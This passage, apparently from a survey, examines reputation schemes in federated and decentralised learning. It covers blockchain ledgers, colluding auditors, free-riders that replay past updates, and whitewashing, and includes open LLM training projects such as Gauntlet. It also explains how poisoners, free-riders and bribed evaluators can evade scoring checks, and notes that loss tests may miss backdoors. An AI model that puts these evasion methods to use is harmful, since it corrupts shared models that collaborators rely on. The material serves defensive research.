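VBFL rejected only about one in ten honest updates, but it excluded nearly a third of honest clients at some point. LBFL rejected so many honest updates that its model was less accurate than one trained with plain federated averaging under four of the five attacks. Abed and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, though they say they chose the most permissive settings at which each one could still train.

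Some federated systems deliberately make honest clients look unusual. In q-fair learning, clients enlarge their updates when the model works badly on their data, so that the server gives those updates more weight. *FUSE* (2026) points out that update length alone can't distinguish these clients from attackers who scale up their updates. Its defence uses a small trusted dataset to help tell them apart, but it still rejected up to 9.7% of honest updates from poorly served clients.

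### Giving clients a way back

Soft exclusion can protect unusual clients, but in FLARE it only delays their loss of all weight if the flags continue, because a client that falls below half the threshold gets zero weight. Another option is to compare clients only with others that have similar data. *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* does this by grouping clients before calculating reputations. Grouping doesn't help a client with no similar peers, such as the only children's hospital in a federation.

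A neutral starting score gives new clients only a little time before they can lose their weight. In FLARE, a new client starts at 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.5, two flags in a row lower its score to 0.2 and remove all its weight. A new attacker also gets full weight in its first round, because its starting score meets the threshold.

PoCQ instead suspends clients and lets them return. It keeps all scores at 0.5 for the first five rounds, when honest updates vary most. After that, three rejections in a row bring a new client below the limit of 0.1, and PoCQ suspends it for five rounds. The client returns with a score of 0.5, and further suspensions last 10, 20 and 40 rounds. PoCQ permanently removes a client only for violations that the records prove and an honest client could not commit, such as submitting a copy of another client's update.

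Under these rules, a client that failed every check would take part in only 15 of the first 50 rounds. Readmitting an attacker does fairly little harm as long as the per-round check detects and rejects its updates. It does more harm when the check misses some attacks, since each return gives the attacker more chances to get past it.

Slow recovery is meant to reduce this risk. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) reports a test in which attackers' scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30. Some attackers then behaved honestly around rounds 40 to 50 and regained part of their reputation. According to the paper, its moving average, with a forgetting factor of 0.9, prevents rapid recovery. But under that formula, a client at 0.3 that received the maximum score for ten rounds would rise to 0.76. A stricter cap on how fast scores can rise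 would slow down attackers, but also honest hospitals that had repaired a broken scanner.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

Under secure aggregation, the server can't tell which client sent a bad update, but it can still record who took part in each bad round. Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, penalise everyone who took part and rely on later rounds to clear the innocent. Their system, FPP, starts all clients with a reputation of 1. In the main experiment, with 12 clients, each round worked as follows:

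1. The server picked nine clients, favouring those with high reputations. They tested the current model on their own data and reported its loss, a measure of error.
2. If the average loss was more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discarded the current model and went back to the approved one. It multiplied the reputation of everyone who had trained in the previous round by 0.85.
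3. Otherwise, it approved the model and multiplied their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
4. The six of the nine clients with the highest losses then trained the model.

Suppose one client ruins every round it joins. The reputations of the five honest clients that train with it fall to 0.85, but each returns to 1 after one good round without the attacker. The attacker never has a good round, so its reputation falls to 0.72 after two bad rounds, 0.44 after five and 0.05 after 18. As its reputation falls, the server picks it less often, so honest clients have more good rounds in which to recover.

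Assumpcao and Villas tested FPP against an attacker that sent noise and one that reversed its updates. The attacker's reputation ended up around 0.05, while honest clients' reputations stayed at 0.85 or higher. FPP recovered from both attacks and reached nearly 80% accuracy under the noise attack, about the same as with no attack. Trimmed mean did about as well, but it requires access to the individual updates.

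FPP may also penalize unusual clients less than systems that inspect updates do. It never compares the children's hospital's update with the others, and it selects the hospital for training more often if the model works badly on children.

It would work less well with more attackers. If three of the 12 clients were malicious and the server picked six at random each round, ten out of 11 rounds would, on average, include at least one attacker. The server would have to discard nearly all of its early training, and honest clients would have few good rounds in which to recover.

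Clients can also lie about their losses. If the approved model has a loss of 1.0 and eight honest clients report 1.0, a ninth can report 3.3 and raise the average to 1.26. The server would then discard a good model and penalise the clients that trained it. A high reported loss also helps the liar get picked for training. Subtler attacks could avoid the limit, because each approved model becomes the new standard. Five rounds that each increased the loss by 20% would all pass, but together they would multiply it by 2.5.

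Working out which client harmed the model is harder in larger groups. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) gave a client a point if its round improved the model more than the previous round did. A client lost a point if its round improved the model less than the next round did, and another if its round made the model worse. With five clients and two per round, an attacker that reversed its updates finished 23 to 27 points below the honest average after 100 rounds. With 100 clients and ten per round, the gap was 1.4 to 5.0 points. Each client in the larger group took part in about ten rounds instead of 40, and shared the credit or blame with nine others instead of one.

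A server can learn more from each round by placing clients in several overlapping groups. In *FedGT* (2023), the server sees only the combined update of each group and tests whether it contains a malicious contribution. Suppose the groups are A and B, C and D, A and C, and B and D. If there is one attacker and only the first and third groups fail the test, the attacker must be A. The server excludes the clients it identifies and combines the remaining clients' updates using secure aggregation. This finds attackers without waiting for many rounds, but it weakens privacy because each update is hidden among fewer others.

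## Storing reputation on a blockchain

In most of the systems described so far, one server calculates and stores the scores. This doesn't work when several organisations need a shared history but none of them trusts another to keep it. If five competing hospitals train a model together and one of them keeps the records, it could lower a rival's score or delete the records of its own bad rounds. The task publishers in Kang and colleagues' system have the same problem, so they post their ratings to a shared ledger. In some projects, the clients exchange models directly, so there is no server to keep scores.

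A blockchain is a ledger with copies on many computers. The computers add entries in blocks, and each block contains a hash of the previous block, which is a short code that changes if anything in that previous block changes. Altering an old entry would therefore break the link to every later block, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that every computer on the network executes in the same way. A smart contract can store clients' scores, update them by a published formula, and hold deposits that it returns or confiscates.

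### One round in BDFL

Zhang, Hua and Qian (2023), in *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain*, describe BDFL, a system with no central server. Each client trains its own model and exchanges it with a few neighbours, while a committee of auditors tests the models. Anyone can become an auditor by leaving a deposit with a smart contract. Models are too large to store on a blockchain, so they travel directly between clients, and the ledger holds the identities, test results and reputations. A round works as follows:

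1. A client receives its neighbours' models, looks up their reputations on the ledger, and rejects models from neighbours with low ones.
2. It asks the auditors to check the rest. They measure each model's accuracy on a shared validation dataset, unless its hash shows that they have already tested it.
3. The smart contract collects the auditors' figures, discards any that are far from the majority, and averages the others. At least two thirds of the auditors must sign the result.
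4. The contract compares this accuracy with recent results, which determines whether the model passes and how its sender's reputation changes.
5. The client averages the models that passed with its own, giving more weight to neighbours with better reputations.

The auditors post the new reputations to the ledger periodically. If *A* is the model's accuracy, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the last 20 rounds, the reputation *R* becomes

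$$R_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} R/2 & \text{if } A < \mu - 2\sigma\\ R & \text{if } \mu - 2\sigma \le A \le \mu\\ R + 0.01\,(A-\mu)/\sigma & \text{if } A > \mu \end{cases}$$

A client with a reputation of 0.5 drops to 0.25 after sending one bad model. Even if all its later models are two standard deviations above average, it needs 13 rounds to recover.

The rule also penalizes honest clients. If their accuracies follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of honest models fall below the cutoff by chance, so a client that the auditors test 100 times would have its score halved two or three times on average. Its average gain is only about 0.004 per round, and gains and losses balance at a score of about 0.35. In the experiments, honest clients started at 0.5 and still reached high scores, probably because accuracy was rising and most new models beat the average of the last 20 rounds.

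A client with a low reputation can return by having the auditors check its model before submission and attaching the proof. Because the ledger lags behind the auditors' tables, clients can ask an auditor for the latest reputations and compare the answer with the ledger later. If the two differ, the client can file a dispute, and a dishonest auditor loses its whole deposit. Clients can't use this procedure to appeal against a test result.

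Other systems put a hash of each model on the ledger, so anyone can check whether a stored model is the one the client submitted. *GFL* (2020), for example, keeps the models on IPFS, a storage network that finds files by their hashes, and uses a smart contract to record each hash.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. Compared with a run without attackers, BDFL's accuracy was 0.73% lower on handwritten digits and 2.49% lower on CIFAR-10. Without the reputation mechanism, accuracy was 10.28% and 19.20% lower. But the clients in that version apparently also accepted models without testing them, so the auditors' tests alone could explain the difference. The record of past behavior did let the auditors catch one attacker that misbehaved in only five of the first 90 rounds. By round 95, it had lost enough reputation for them to expel it.

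### What the ledger guarantees

A working blockchain fixes the order of entries, makes them very hard to change, and lets everyone check that the scores follow the published rules. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers control less than a third of the computers that maintain it. A blockchain run by five hospitals with one computer each can therefore tolerate one corrupt member but not two. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) adds that attackers can take over weakly protected networks by gaining a majority, and that faulty smart contracts can compromise the records.

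Storing reputation scores on a blockchain does not make them accurate, because the ledger preserves a wrong score as faithfully as a correct one. In simulations in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, one weak evaluation method let malicious clients' reputations reach about 0.85 under a stealthy backdoor attack with non-IID data. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* limits itself to tasks such as image classification, where evaluators can check answers against a public benchmark, and notes that open-ended tasks would need another way to judge models.

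BDFL could also underrate the children's hospital. BDFL's auditors build their validation data from samples that clients contribute, and reject a sample if the initial model does much worse on it than on the existing data. They might reject the hospital's sample for that reason and then test its models only on data from adults. All the honest auditors would report the same low accuracy, and the hospital's reputation would fall even though everyone had followed the rules.

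A ledger can't show that two accounts belong to different parties. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) addresses this by having an outside authority, such as a licensing board, vouch for each hospital. Its smart contract rejected all 15,785 submissions from fake hospitals during training.

The ledger could not stop real hospitals from sending bad updates. When the two largest of ten hospitals reversed their labels, a model that predicts deaths in hospital scored an average of 0.41 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing the plain average of the updates with the median, an ordinary per-round filter, raised the score to 0.89.

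### Evaluators who collude

Majority rule protects BDFL against a few dishonest auditors. Suppose there are nine auditors, so a result needs six signatures. If three collude, the six honest ones can still approve the correct result. If four or five collude, neither side has enough signatures, so the colluders can block every decision. If six collude, they can approve a poisoned model. The contract would then treat the three honest reports as outliers, and the honest auditors could eventually lose their deposits.

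Deposits make it more expensive to gain control by registering extra auditors. If there are nine honest auditors and each auditor must deposit $1,000, an attacker would have to deposit $5,000 to register the five auditors it needs to block decisions, or $18,000 to register the 18 it needs to approve its own models. The attacker gets this money back if the attack isn't detected, so whether the deposits are enough to deter it depends on the chance of being caught as well as what the attack is worth.

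Bribing an existing auditor may be cheaper. If a dishonest auditor has a 20% chance of losing a $1,000 deposit, its expected loss is $200, so a $300 bribe is worth taking. BDFL confiscates an auditor's deposit only after the auditor has submitted more than a set number of false test results, so the first few don't put the deposit at risk.

The contract can't measure a model's true accuracy, so it penalizes evaluators who disagree with the majority. This gives a lazy evaluator a reason to copy the others' figures instead of running the test. One remedy is commit-reveal, in which evaluators first post a hash of their verdict and disclose the verdict only after everyone has committed. This would not stop evaluators from agreeing on their answers in private. *MAGNET* (2026), a design for training models across volunteers' computers, includes commit-reveal and graded penalties. The code has been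 tested, but not on a public network with real adversaries.

### Blockchain or signed log

Zhang and colleagues ran their simulation on one desktop computer, and their results don't cover fees or delays. Tertulino and colleagues measured both for a simpler task, in which each of ten hospitals recorded one hash per round. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, this would cost about $28 per round at the prices they assumed. On Arbitrum, which processes transactions separately and posts compressed records to Ethereum, it would cost about $0.14 per round, not counting some data fees. The model's size doesn't affect the cost because only its hash is recorded.

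Transactions took a median of 10.6 seconds to confirm on an Ethereum test network and 1.2 seconds on Arbitrum's. A hospital took five seconds to train its small model. These delays would matter much less for a large model that takes 20 minutes per round.

Fees on public blockchains are also unpredictable. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) notes that Ethereum's price per unit of computation has risen from a baseline of 20 gwei (billionths of the network's currency) to more than 500 at busy times. At 500 gwei, the ten hospitals' $28 round would cost about $700. The paper proposes a separate blockchain with fixed fees, but someone has to find computers to run it and keep its software secure.

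A plain signed log avoids most of this overhead. After each round, the server publishes an entry with the hashes of the updates, the test results, the new scores and a hash of the previous entry, and signs it. The clients keep copies. If the server later changes an old score, any client can produce two conflicting entries, both signed by the server.

The case for a log is strongest when participants already trust a central party. The hospitals in Tertulino and colleagues' work have to trust both the authority that vouches for them and the server that combines their updates, so they would probably lose little by having that server sign a log. The people Kuo and colleagues interviewed dealt with distrust through coordinators and contracts, so they might well prefer a log too.

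One argument for a blockchain is that a server keeping a log could show different versions to different clients, leave out a submission, or stop publishing. Clients can detect conflicting versions by comparing their latest hashes. They can also require several members to countersign each entry, although countersigning starts to resemble a small blockchain. A log also provides no way to confiscate a deposit. Hospitals can go to court instead, but anonymous strangers usually can't, so a blockchain makes more sense for them.

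### Serverless learning without a ledger

Clients can also track reputation without a shared history. In *RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025), each client keeps its own scores for its neighbours, which avoids the computation and storage that a blockchain requires. The client bases each score on how similar the neighbour's model is to its own, how many parameters have changed, how late the model arrives, and how many messages the neighbour sends. It ignores models from neighbours whose scores fall below a threshold and weights the others by reputation.

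RepuNet gives a measure more weight the further it departs from the neighbour's usual behaviour. Suppose all four measures are normally 0.9, and the neighbour then floods the network with messages, which lowers one of them to 0.2. Equal weights would give a score of 0.73. RepuNet puts almost all the weight on the measure that changed, so the round's score is close to 0.2. This should work well against sudden attacks, but less well against a neighbour that has misbehaved from the beginning, because there is no earlier normal behaviour to compare with.

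In RepuNet, clients can combine their own scores with the average of their neighbours' reported scores. This helps when a client has had little contact with another, but it also allows false praise, as task publishers' recommendations do. Unlike subjective logic, RepuNet doesn't discount reports from unreliable neighbours, and it leaves Sybil attacks out of scope. In tests with up to 25 clients, it achieved F1 scores above 95% on handwritten digits and about 76% on CIFAR-10.

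The scheme by Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, in *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning*, uses scores to decide who gets a client's model. It assumes that phones and similar devices can send only a few models per round. Each client ranks the peers that ask for its model by

$$S = \bigl(\beta\,T + (1-\beta)\,N\bigr)\,Q$$

where *Q* is the share of its own requests that the peer has answered, *T* is the share of the peer's models that have passed a Multi-Krum filter, and *N* is the share of rounds in which the peer has not asked for a model. A peer that answered eight of ten requests, had six of those eight models pass, and asked in half the rounds gets a score of 0.5 with β at one half. A peer that never shares gets 0, however good its models are.

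A client uses a similar formula to choose which peers to ask. This formula also multiplies by *Q*, which starts at zero, so the client ranks a peer it has never asked below any peer with a positive score. Early partners could therefore keep choosing each other over newcomers.

Herath and colleagues tested groups of 20 and 50 clients on two image datasets. Five clients in the smaller group and ten in the larger were selfish. These sent between zero and four models per round, while cooperative clients could send five. Cooperative clients received more models and ended up with more accurate ones. On CIFAR-10, the selfish clients' accuracy rose as they shared more.

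When each client keeps its own private reputation scores, there is no central record to corrupt, but clients can disagree about whom to trust. If one client excludes an attacker, the attacker can still send models to its other neighbours, which must each identify it themselves unless they share scores.

### Open training of language models

The largest working examples of reputation on a blockchain come from projects that let strangers help train a language model for pay. These projects aren't quite federated learning, because participants train on public web text instead of private data. Using public text makes updates easier to score, since honest ones should look broadly alike.

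*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system called Gauntlet. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency for AI work. Participants upload their updates to cloud storage and post the access keys on the blockchain. Validators, who must put money at stake, download and test the updates.

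A validator applies a small part of a peer's update to the model and measures how much the model's error (its loss) falls on a random sample of text. These scores vary a lot from round to round, even when the peer does nothing differently, so the validator uses them only to rank the five or so peers it tests in a round. It feeds each ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating therefore reflects which peers it has outranked over many rounds.

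To catch peers that copy someone else's update, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of text. An update should reduce the error more on the text the peer trained on than on other text. The validator tracks this with a moving average:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(\ell_{\text{assigned}} - \ell_{\text{random}})$$

Here ℓ is the loss on each kind of text, and the sign is +1 or −1. A copier does better on its assigned text only about half the time, so its μ stays near zero. The validator also multiplies μ by 0.75 whenever a peer misses a deadline, sends a badly formatted update or falls too far behind the current model, so four failures in a row reduce μ by about two thirds.

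The peer's final score is μ times its rating. To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's and squares the results. A peer ten points above the lowest score therefore earns ten times as much as ten peers combined that are each one point above it, which discourages people from splitting their computers among many accounts. The top 15 peers have equal weight in the combined update, and the rest have none.

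Gauntlet trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The model scored within half a point of a centrally trained one, or slightly above it, on three standard tests, though Gauntlet's peers may have used more text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss some malicious behaviour, and that a peer can send a harmful update before its score falls. They scale all updates to the same length to limit the damage. The loss test would also tend to miss a backdoor, for the same reason accuracy tests do.

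In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times as large on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Each peer needed at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, so only people with access to expensive hardware could take part. At least 70 peers took part over the run. On average, 24.4 peers were active in each round, and Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20.

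The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. The run shows that a scoring system can keep a large open project going. It is weaker evidence that the scores stopped attackers, because the model was compared with other models, not with one from the same run without scoring.

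Control was more centralized than the use of a blockchain might suggest. In the 2025 run, the validator with the largest stake chose the top 15 peers and supplied the official copy of the model. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), which analyses nearly two years of network data, proposes changes that would tie rewards more closely to performance.

In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the larger run, left Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), it accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper, of keeping control over the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to the company's projects. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied having the power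 to do so.

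## Free-riders

A free-rider takes the shared model while contributing little or no training, and hides this from the server. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to study the problem in this setting. They suggested that a client might free-ride because it lacks suitable data, worries about the privacy of the data it has, or wants to save computing power. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, add a commercial motive, since in fields where data are scarce, such as drug discovery, the finished model may be very valuable to a company that supplied no data.

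### What counts as free-riding

Free-riders differ from poisoners in their intent. A free-rider wants a good model, so it tries to send fake updates that do no harm. Unlike an honest client that contributes little, it hides how little it contributes. A clinic with 50 patients that reports 50 records and trains on all of them is honest. A phone that is offline in most rounds is honest too, because it doesn't claim to have trained in those rounds.

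A hospital that trains on 100 of its 1,000 records but reports 1,000 is free-riding on the other 900, because federated averaging gives it ten times the weight its work deserves. Reporting 100 would be ungenerous but honest. Kang and colleagues looked for lazy clients, which overreport in the same way, by checking whether training time matched the reported amount of data. A client can defeat this check by training on the same few records repeatedly. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tests a free-rider of this kind, which duplicates a very small dataset until it matches the average size.

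A client can contribute nothing without free-riding. For example, a hospital's records may duplicate another hospital's. A software bug can also return the model untrained, which looks the same as a deliberate fake.

*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes anonymous free-riders, which have no data or computing power, from selfish ones, which have both but don't use them. Selfish free-riders are harder to catch because they can do some real training when they expect a test.

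### How free-riders pretend to train

Free-riders have three basic methods:

- Random updates: the client fills its update with random numbers, ideally about as large as those in honest updates.
- Returning the received model: the client sends back what it got, which amounts to an update of zero. The server can spot an exact copy, so Fraboni and colleagues add noise that shrinks over time, as honest updates do.
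- Replaying past changes: the client subtracts the previous shared model from the current one and sends the difference. If the model's one parameter has just moved from 1.00 to 1.34, the client sends +0.34. Adding noise stops several free-riders from sending identical updates.

Random updates can ruin the model the free-rider wants. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured the best model a free-rider could obtain. With one free-rider among ten clients and ordinary federated averaging, its digit-recognition model was 10.75% accurate when it sent random updates, about the same as guessing, and 98.05% accurate when it replayed past changes.

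Fraboni and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, free-riders that return the received model don't change where training ends up on average. This holds with or without added noise. However, they do slow training down. Suppose honest clients alone would halve the distance to the best model in each round, and free-riders hold a share *q* of the total weight. Each round then leaves

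$$0.5(1-q) + q$$

of the distance. Getting within 1% of the starting distance takes seven rounds with no free-riders, 17 if they hold half the weight and 90 if they hold 90% of it.

Their experiments used five honest clients and up to 45 free-riders. When the free-riders claimed half of all the data, a model trained on Shakespeare's plays still converged in the planned number of rounds. When they claimed 90%, the model did not converge in that time, but it already predicted the next character about as accurately as one trained with honest clients alone. A few free-riders may therefore be more of a problem for fairness than for the model.

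### Why agreement can reward a replay

A replayed update is an average of many clients' work, so it can agree with the consensus better than an honest update does. Suppose each honest update consists of a shared part of length 1, which stays the same from round to round, and random noise of length 2. With nine honest clients, averaging cuts the noise to a length of about 0.67. In a model with many parameters, independent noise is almost at right angles to everything else, which gives these cosine similarities:

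| What the client sends | Similarity to this round's average | Similarity to last round's average | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.54 | 0.37 | |
| Random numbers | 0 | 0 | Low agreement |
| Received model | undefined | undefined | An update of zero |
| Received model plus noise | 0 | 0 | Low agreement |
| Exact replay | 0.69 | 1.00 | Matches the last change |
| Replay plus noise of length 2 | 0.36 | 0.52 | Closer to the last change than to this one |

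A free-rider that sends back an exact copy of the server's last change to the global model gets the highest agreement score, so a reputation system based on agreement would give it a higher reputation than the clients that train. A server that also compares updates with its own last change would detect the copy immediately. Adding noise to the copy hides the exact match but lowers the agreement score.

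Experiments show the same weakness. Xu and Lyu tested their system, RFFL, only on free-riders that sent random numbers, and it removed them within five rounds. When Chen and colleagues tested RFFL against a free-rider that replayed past changes to the model, the free-rider obtained a digit-recognition model with 87.74% accuracy. Replay worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the free-rider's model reached only 20.59%, compared with 86.45% under federated averaging. This may be because successive changes to that model were less similar to one another.

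Accuracy tests can miss replays too, because another step in the last direction may still improve the model, or at least not harm it. Chen and colleagues also tested a system that scores clients on the server's held-out data. The free-rider reached 77.52% accuracy on digits and 56.43% on CIFAR-10 by replaying.

### Looking for evidence of training

Lin and colleagues tried to detect fake updates by their statistics. Their first detector, a neural network called an autoencoder, compresses each update and flags those it can't reconstruct well. It failed on one set of random updates because their numbers were so small that they were the easiest to reconstruct. A second detector missed replays early in training when the server added only a small part of each round's average update to the model. The change between two shared models was then much smaller than an honest update, and its numbers were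 less spread out, so they added the spread as a signal. The improved detector could pick out one free-rider among 100 clients, but when 20 free-riders sent noisy replays, no threshold separated them cleanly from honest clients.

Later methods test more directly whether clients have trained. In one version of FRIDA, the server gives every client the same 100 labelled examples in each round to train on along with its own data. It then checks whether each update points in a direction that would reduce the error on those examples. When ten of 100 clients with similar data were free-riders, this method achieved F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94. Comparing each update with that of a randomly chosen client scored 0.08 to 0.22.

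A selfish free-rider can pass this test by training only on the 100 examples. Recasens and colleagues found that a version measuring the error on those examples still caught the free-rider. Another version estimates the mix of labels in a client's data from its update, and needs no extra work from the client. All these methods require access to individual updates, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

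Chen and colleagues' method requires each client to report how often each parameter in one layer changed by more than average during its training steps. A free-rider takes no steps, so it has to invent the record. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, found that free-riders could still produce convincing records by replaying past models. The server also has all the past models, so Nakamura's solution, S2-WEF, can calculate the record a replay would produce. It then looks for clients whose records resemble that one, as well as for clients that differ from the rest.

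Nakamura tested S2-WEF with ten clients, one of which began free-riding in the third round. S2-WEF averaged an F1 of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, its F1 against exact replays was 0.98, while a version of Chen and colleagues' method that used only the current round's records scored 0. A client could still learn to forge honest-looking records, a problem Nakamura leaves open.

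### What adding up the evidence gains

A free-rider that never trains leaves evidence in every round, so even a weak test should eventually expose it. Suppose a test flags free-riders in 40% of rounds and honest clients in 10%, and its mistakes are independent from round to round. If the server accuses every client flagged in at least seven of 30 rounds, it catches 98% of free-riders and wrongly accuses under 3% of honest clients.

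This matters most in large groups. If the earlier example had 100 honest clients instead of nine, an honest update would have a similarity of 0.46 to this round's average and 0.44 to the previous round's, while a noisy replay would have 0.44 and 0.45. Ordinary variation could easily hide such a small difference in one round, but the difference is in the same direction every round.

Nakamura's results seem to contradict this. Chen and colleagues' original method adds up each client's records over all rounds. When 30% of clients behaved honestly for two rounds and then began free-riding, using only the current round's records improved the average F1 in 24 of 32 settings. When clients had similar digit data, the average F1 against noisy replays rose from 0.20 to 0.93. But when clients had similar data from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, using only the current round's records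 gave worse results against all four attacks. The F1 against random updates fell from 0.99 to 0.

These results are evidence against adding up raw measurements, but not against counting verdicts. Under the beta system, a client with two good rounds drops below 0.5 after three bad ones, so two honest rounds would hardly protect it. Counting verdicts still requires a test that can recognise a replay.

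Accumulation also repeats mistakes about honest clients, and different tests confuse different ones:

- The children's hospital's updates disagree with the others, so they can look like noise.
- A general hospital with very typical patients may send updates that resemble the last shared change, and so look like a replay.
- A client whose data the model already fits has little left to change, so its updates may be close to zero.
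- A clinic with little data may contribute no more than a client that skipped most of its training.

In one of Nakamura's five runs on non-IID income data, an honest client's record happened to resemble a simulated replay, and the resulting false accusations lowered the average results. With no free-riders present, S2-WEF flagged about 9% of honest clients' records on the income data and 10% on CIFAR-10. FRIDA also performed worse when clients' data differed. With one free-rider among eight clients on CIFAR-10, the F1 of its first method fell from 0.86 when clients had similar data to 0.34 when their data was very different.

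*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) mixes free-riders with "Mavericks", honest clients with unusual but informative data. It reports that its contribution scores still separated the two groups well.

Offline devices are easier to tell apart from free-riders, provided the server doesn't treat absence as misconduct. FLARE's penalty for rare participation lowers the score of a phone that is often out of range. A free-rider can avoid the penalty by joining every round, which takes almost no effort.

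### When honest training pays better

Detection deters free-riders only if they lose something when caught. Nakamura's system discards their updates but still sends every client the same model, so a free-rider loses nothing. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) attributes free-riding to rewarding everyone according to the shared model's accuracy. It proposes paying clients according to a score instead, so that pretending to contribute is no longer a stable choice.

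Suppose the finished model is worth $100,000 to a hospital and training costs $20,000. If the hospital only pretends to train, it spends nothing, but the model is slightly worse and worth only $98,000. If everyone gets the model, the hospital nets $80,000 by training honestly and $98,000 by pretending.

Now suppose the server excludes suspected free-riders before the model becomes useful. Let *p* be the chance that it catches a free-rider and *f* the chance that it wrongly excludes an honest client. Training pays better, in thousands of dollars, when

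$$100(1-f) - 20 > 98(1-p)$$

With no false accusations, a *p* of just over 18% is enough. False accusations raise the bar because they take away part of the reward for honesty:

| Rule | Training honestly | Pretending |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model | $80,000 | $98,000 |
| *p* = 50%, *f* = 0 | $80,000 | $49,000 |
| *p* = 50%, *f* = 10% | $70,000 | $49,000 |
| *p* = 50%, *f* = 60% | $20,000 | $49,000 |

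The last row could describe the children's hospital under a filter that often wrongly flags it as a cheat. If the hospital knew how likely this was, it would do better to send replays that look like everyone else's updates.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter free-riding. RFFL gives low scorers a weaker model, but if that model is worth 90% as much as the one a successful free-rider gets, free-riding still earns the hospital $88,200, so it would free-ride even if the server caught it every time. Late detection also weakens the penalty, because a free-rider excluded in round 90 of 100 already has a nearly finished model.

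*Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) simulated such incentives in a network without a server. Each of 2,500 devices exchanged models with four neighbours and tended to copy the strategy of neighbours that were doing better. Free-riders trained for their own benefit but didn't share the results. Training reduced a device's payoff by 3 units and communication by 0.5. Sharing was worthwhile early, when it improved accuracy a lot, but as those gains shrank, the proportion of devices that cooperated fell below 5%.

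With reputation, cooperation rose to nearly 100%, and average accuracy was about 82% instead of 70%. Each device had a multiplier that started at 1, rose by 0.1 when the device shared and fell by 0.1 when it didn't, and stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. The simulation multiplied gains by this number and divided losses by it, so a loss of 3.5 counted as 2.3 for a device with the best reputation and 7 for one with the worst.

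Huynh and colleagues assume that the reputation system always correctly identifies who shared, and they add the bonus directly to each device's payoff. A real network would need some source for the bonus, and if its scores measured agreement, clients that replayed past changes could collect the bonus too.

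## Whitewashing, newcomers and clients rarely seen

Whitewashing means leaving with a bad score and returning under a new identity. It can undermine every penalty a reputation system imposes, from a lower weight to permanent exclusion, because a penalty works only if the client can't escape it. The score that newcomers receive largely determines how much of the penalty a returning client escapes.

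### Why the starting score limits punishment

The argument has four premises:

1. A client can get a new identity for free.
2. The server can't tell that the new identity belongs to an old client.
3. The server therefore gives every new identity the same starting score, $R_0$, and treats it like any other client with that score.
4. Clients prefer a higher score to a lower one.

A client whose score falls below $R_0$ therefore does better by rejoining as a newcomer, so penalties can only take away what it has earned above $R_0$. For example, a FLARE client at 0.8 that misbehaves three times loses 0.15 each time and falls to 0.35. Rejoining at 0.5 cancels the third penalty and would cancel any further ones.

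Designers have chosen very different starting scores:

| System | Starting score | How the server treats a newcomer | Penalties that rejoining cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPP | 1, the maximum | As likely to be picked as the best client | All of them |
| FLARE | 0.5 | Full weight if the threshold is 0.5 | Those below 0.5 |
| Co-utility system | 0, the minimum | Ignores up to half of its updates | None |

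In FPP, everyone who trained in a bad round loses reputation. If clients could freely create new identities, an attacker could rejoin with a score of 1 after each attack, while the honest clients that trained alongside it stood at 0.85. Those honest clients would then have a reason to rejoin too. Assumpcao and Villas call their starting score optimistic, and their experiments used a fixed group of 12 clients. Younesi and colleagues assume that FLARE's clients can't forge identities.

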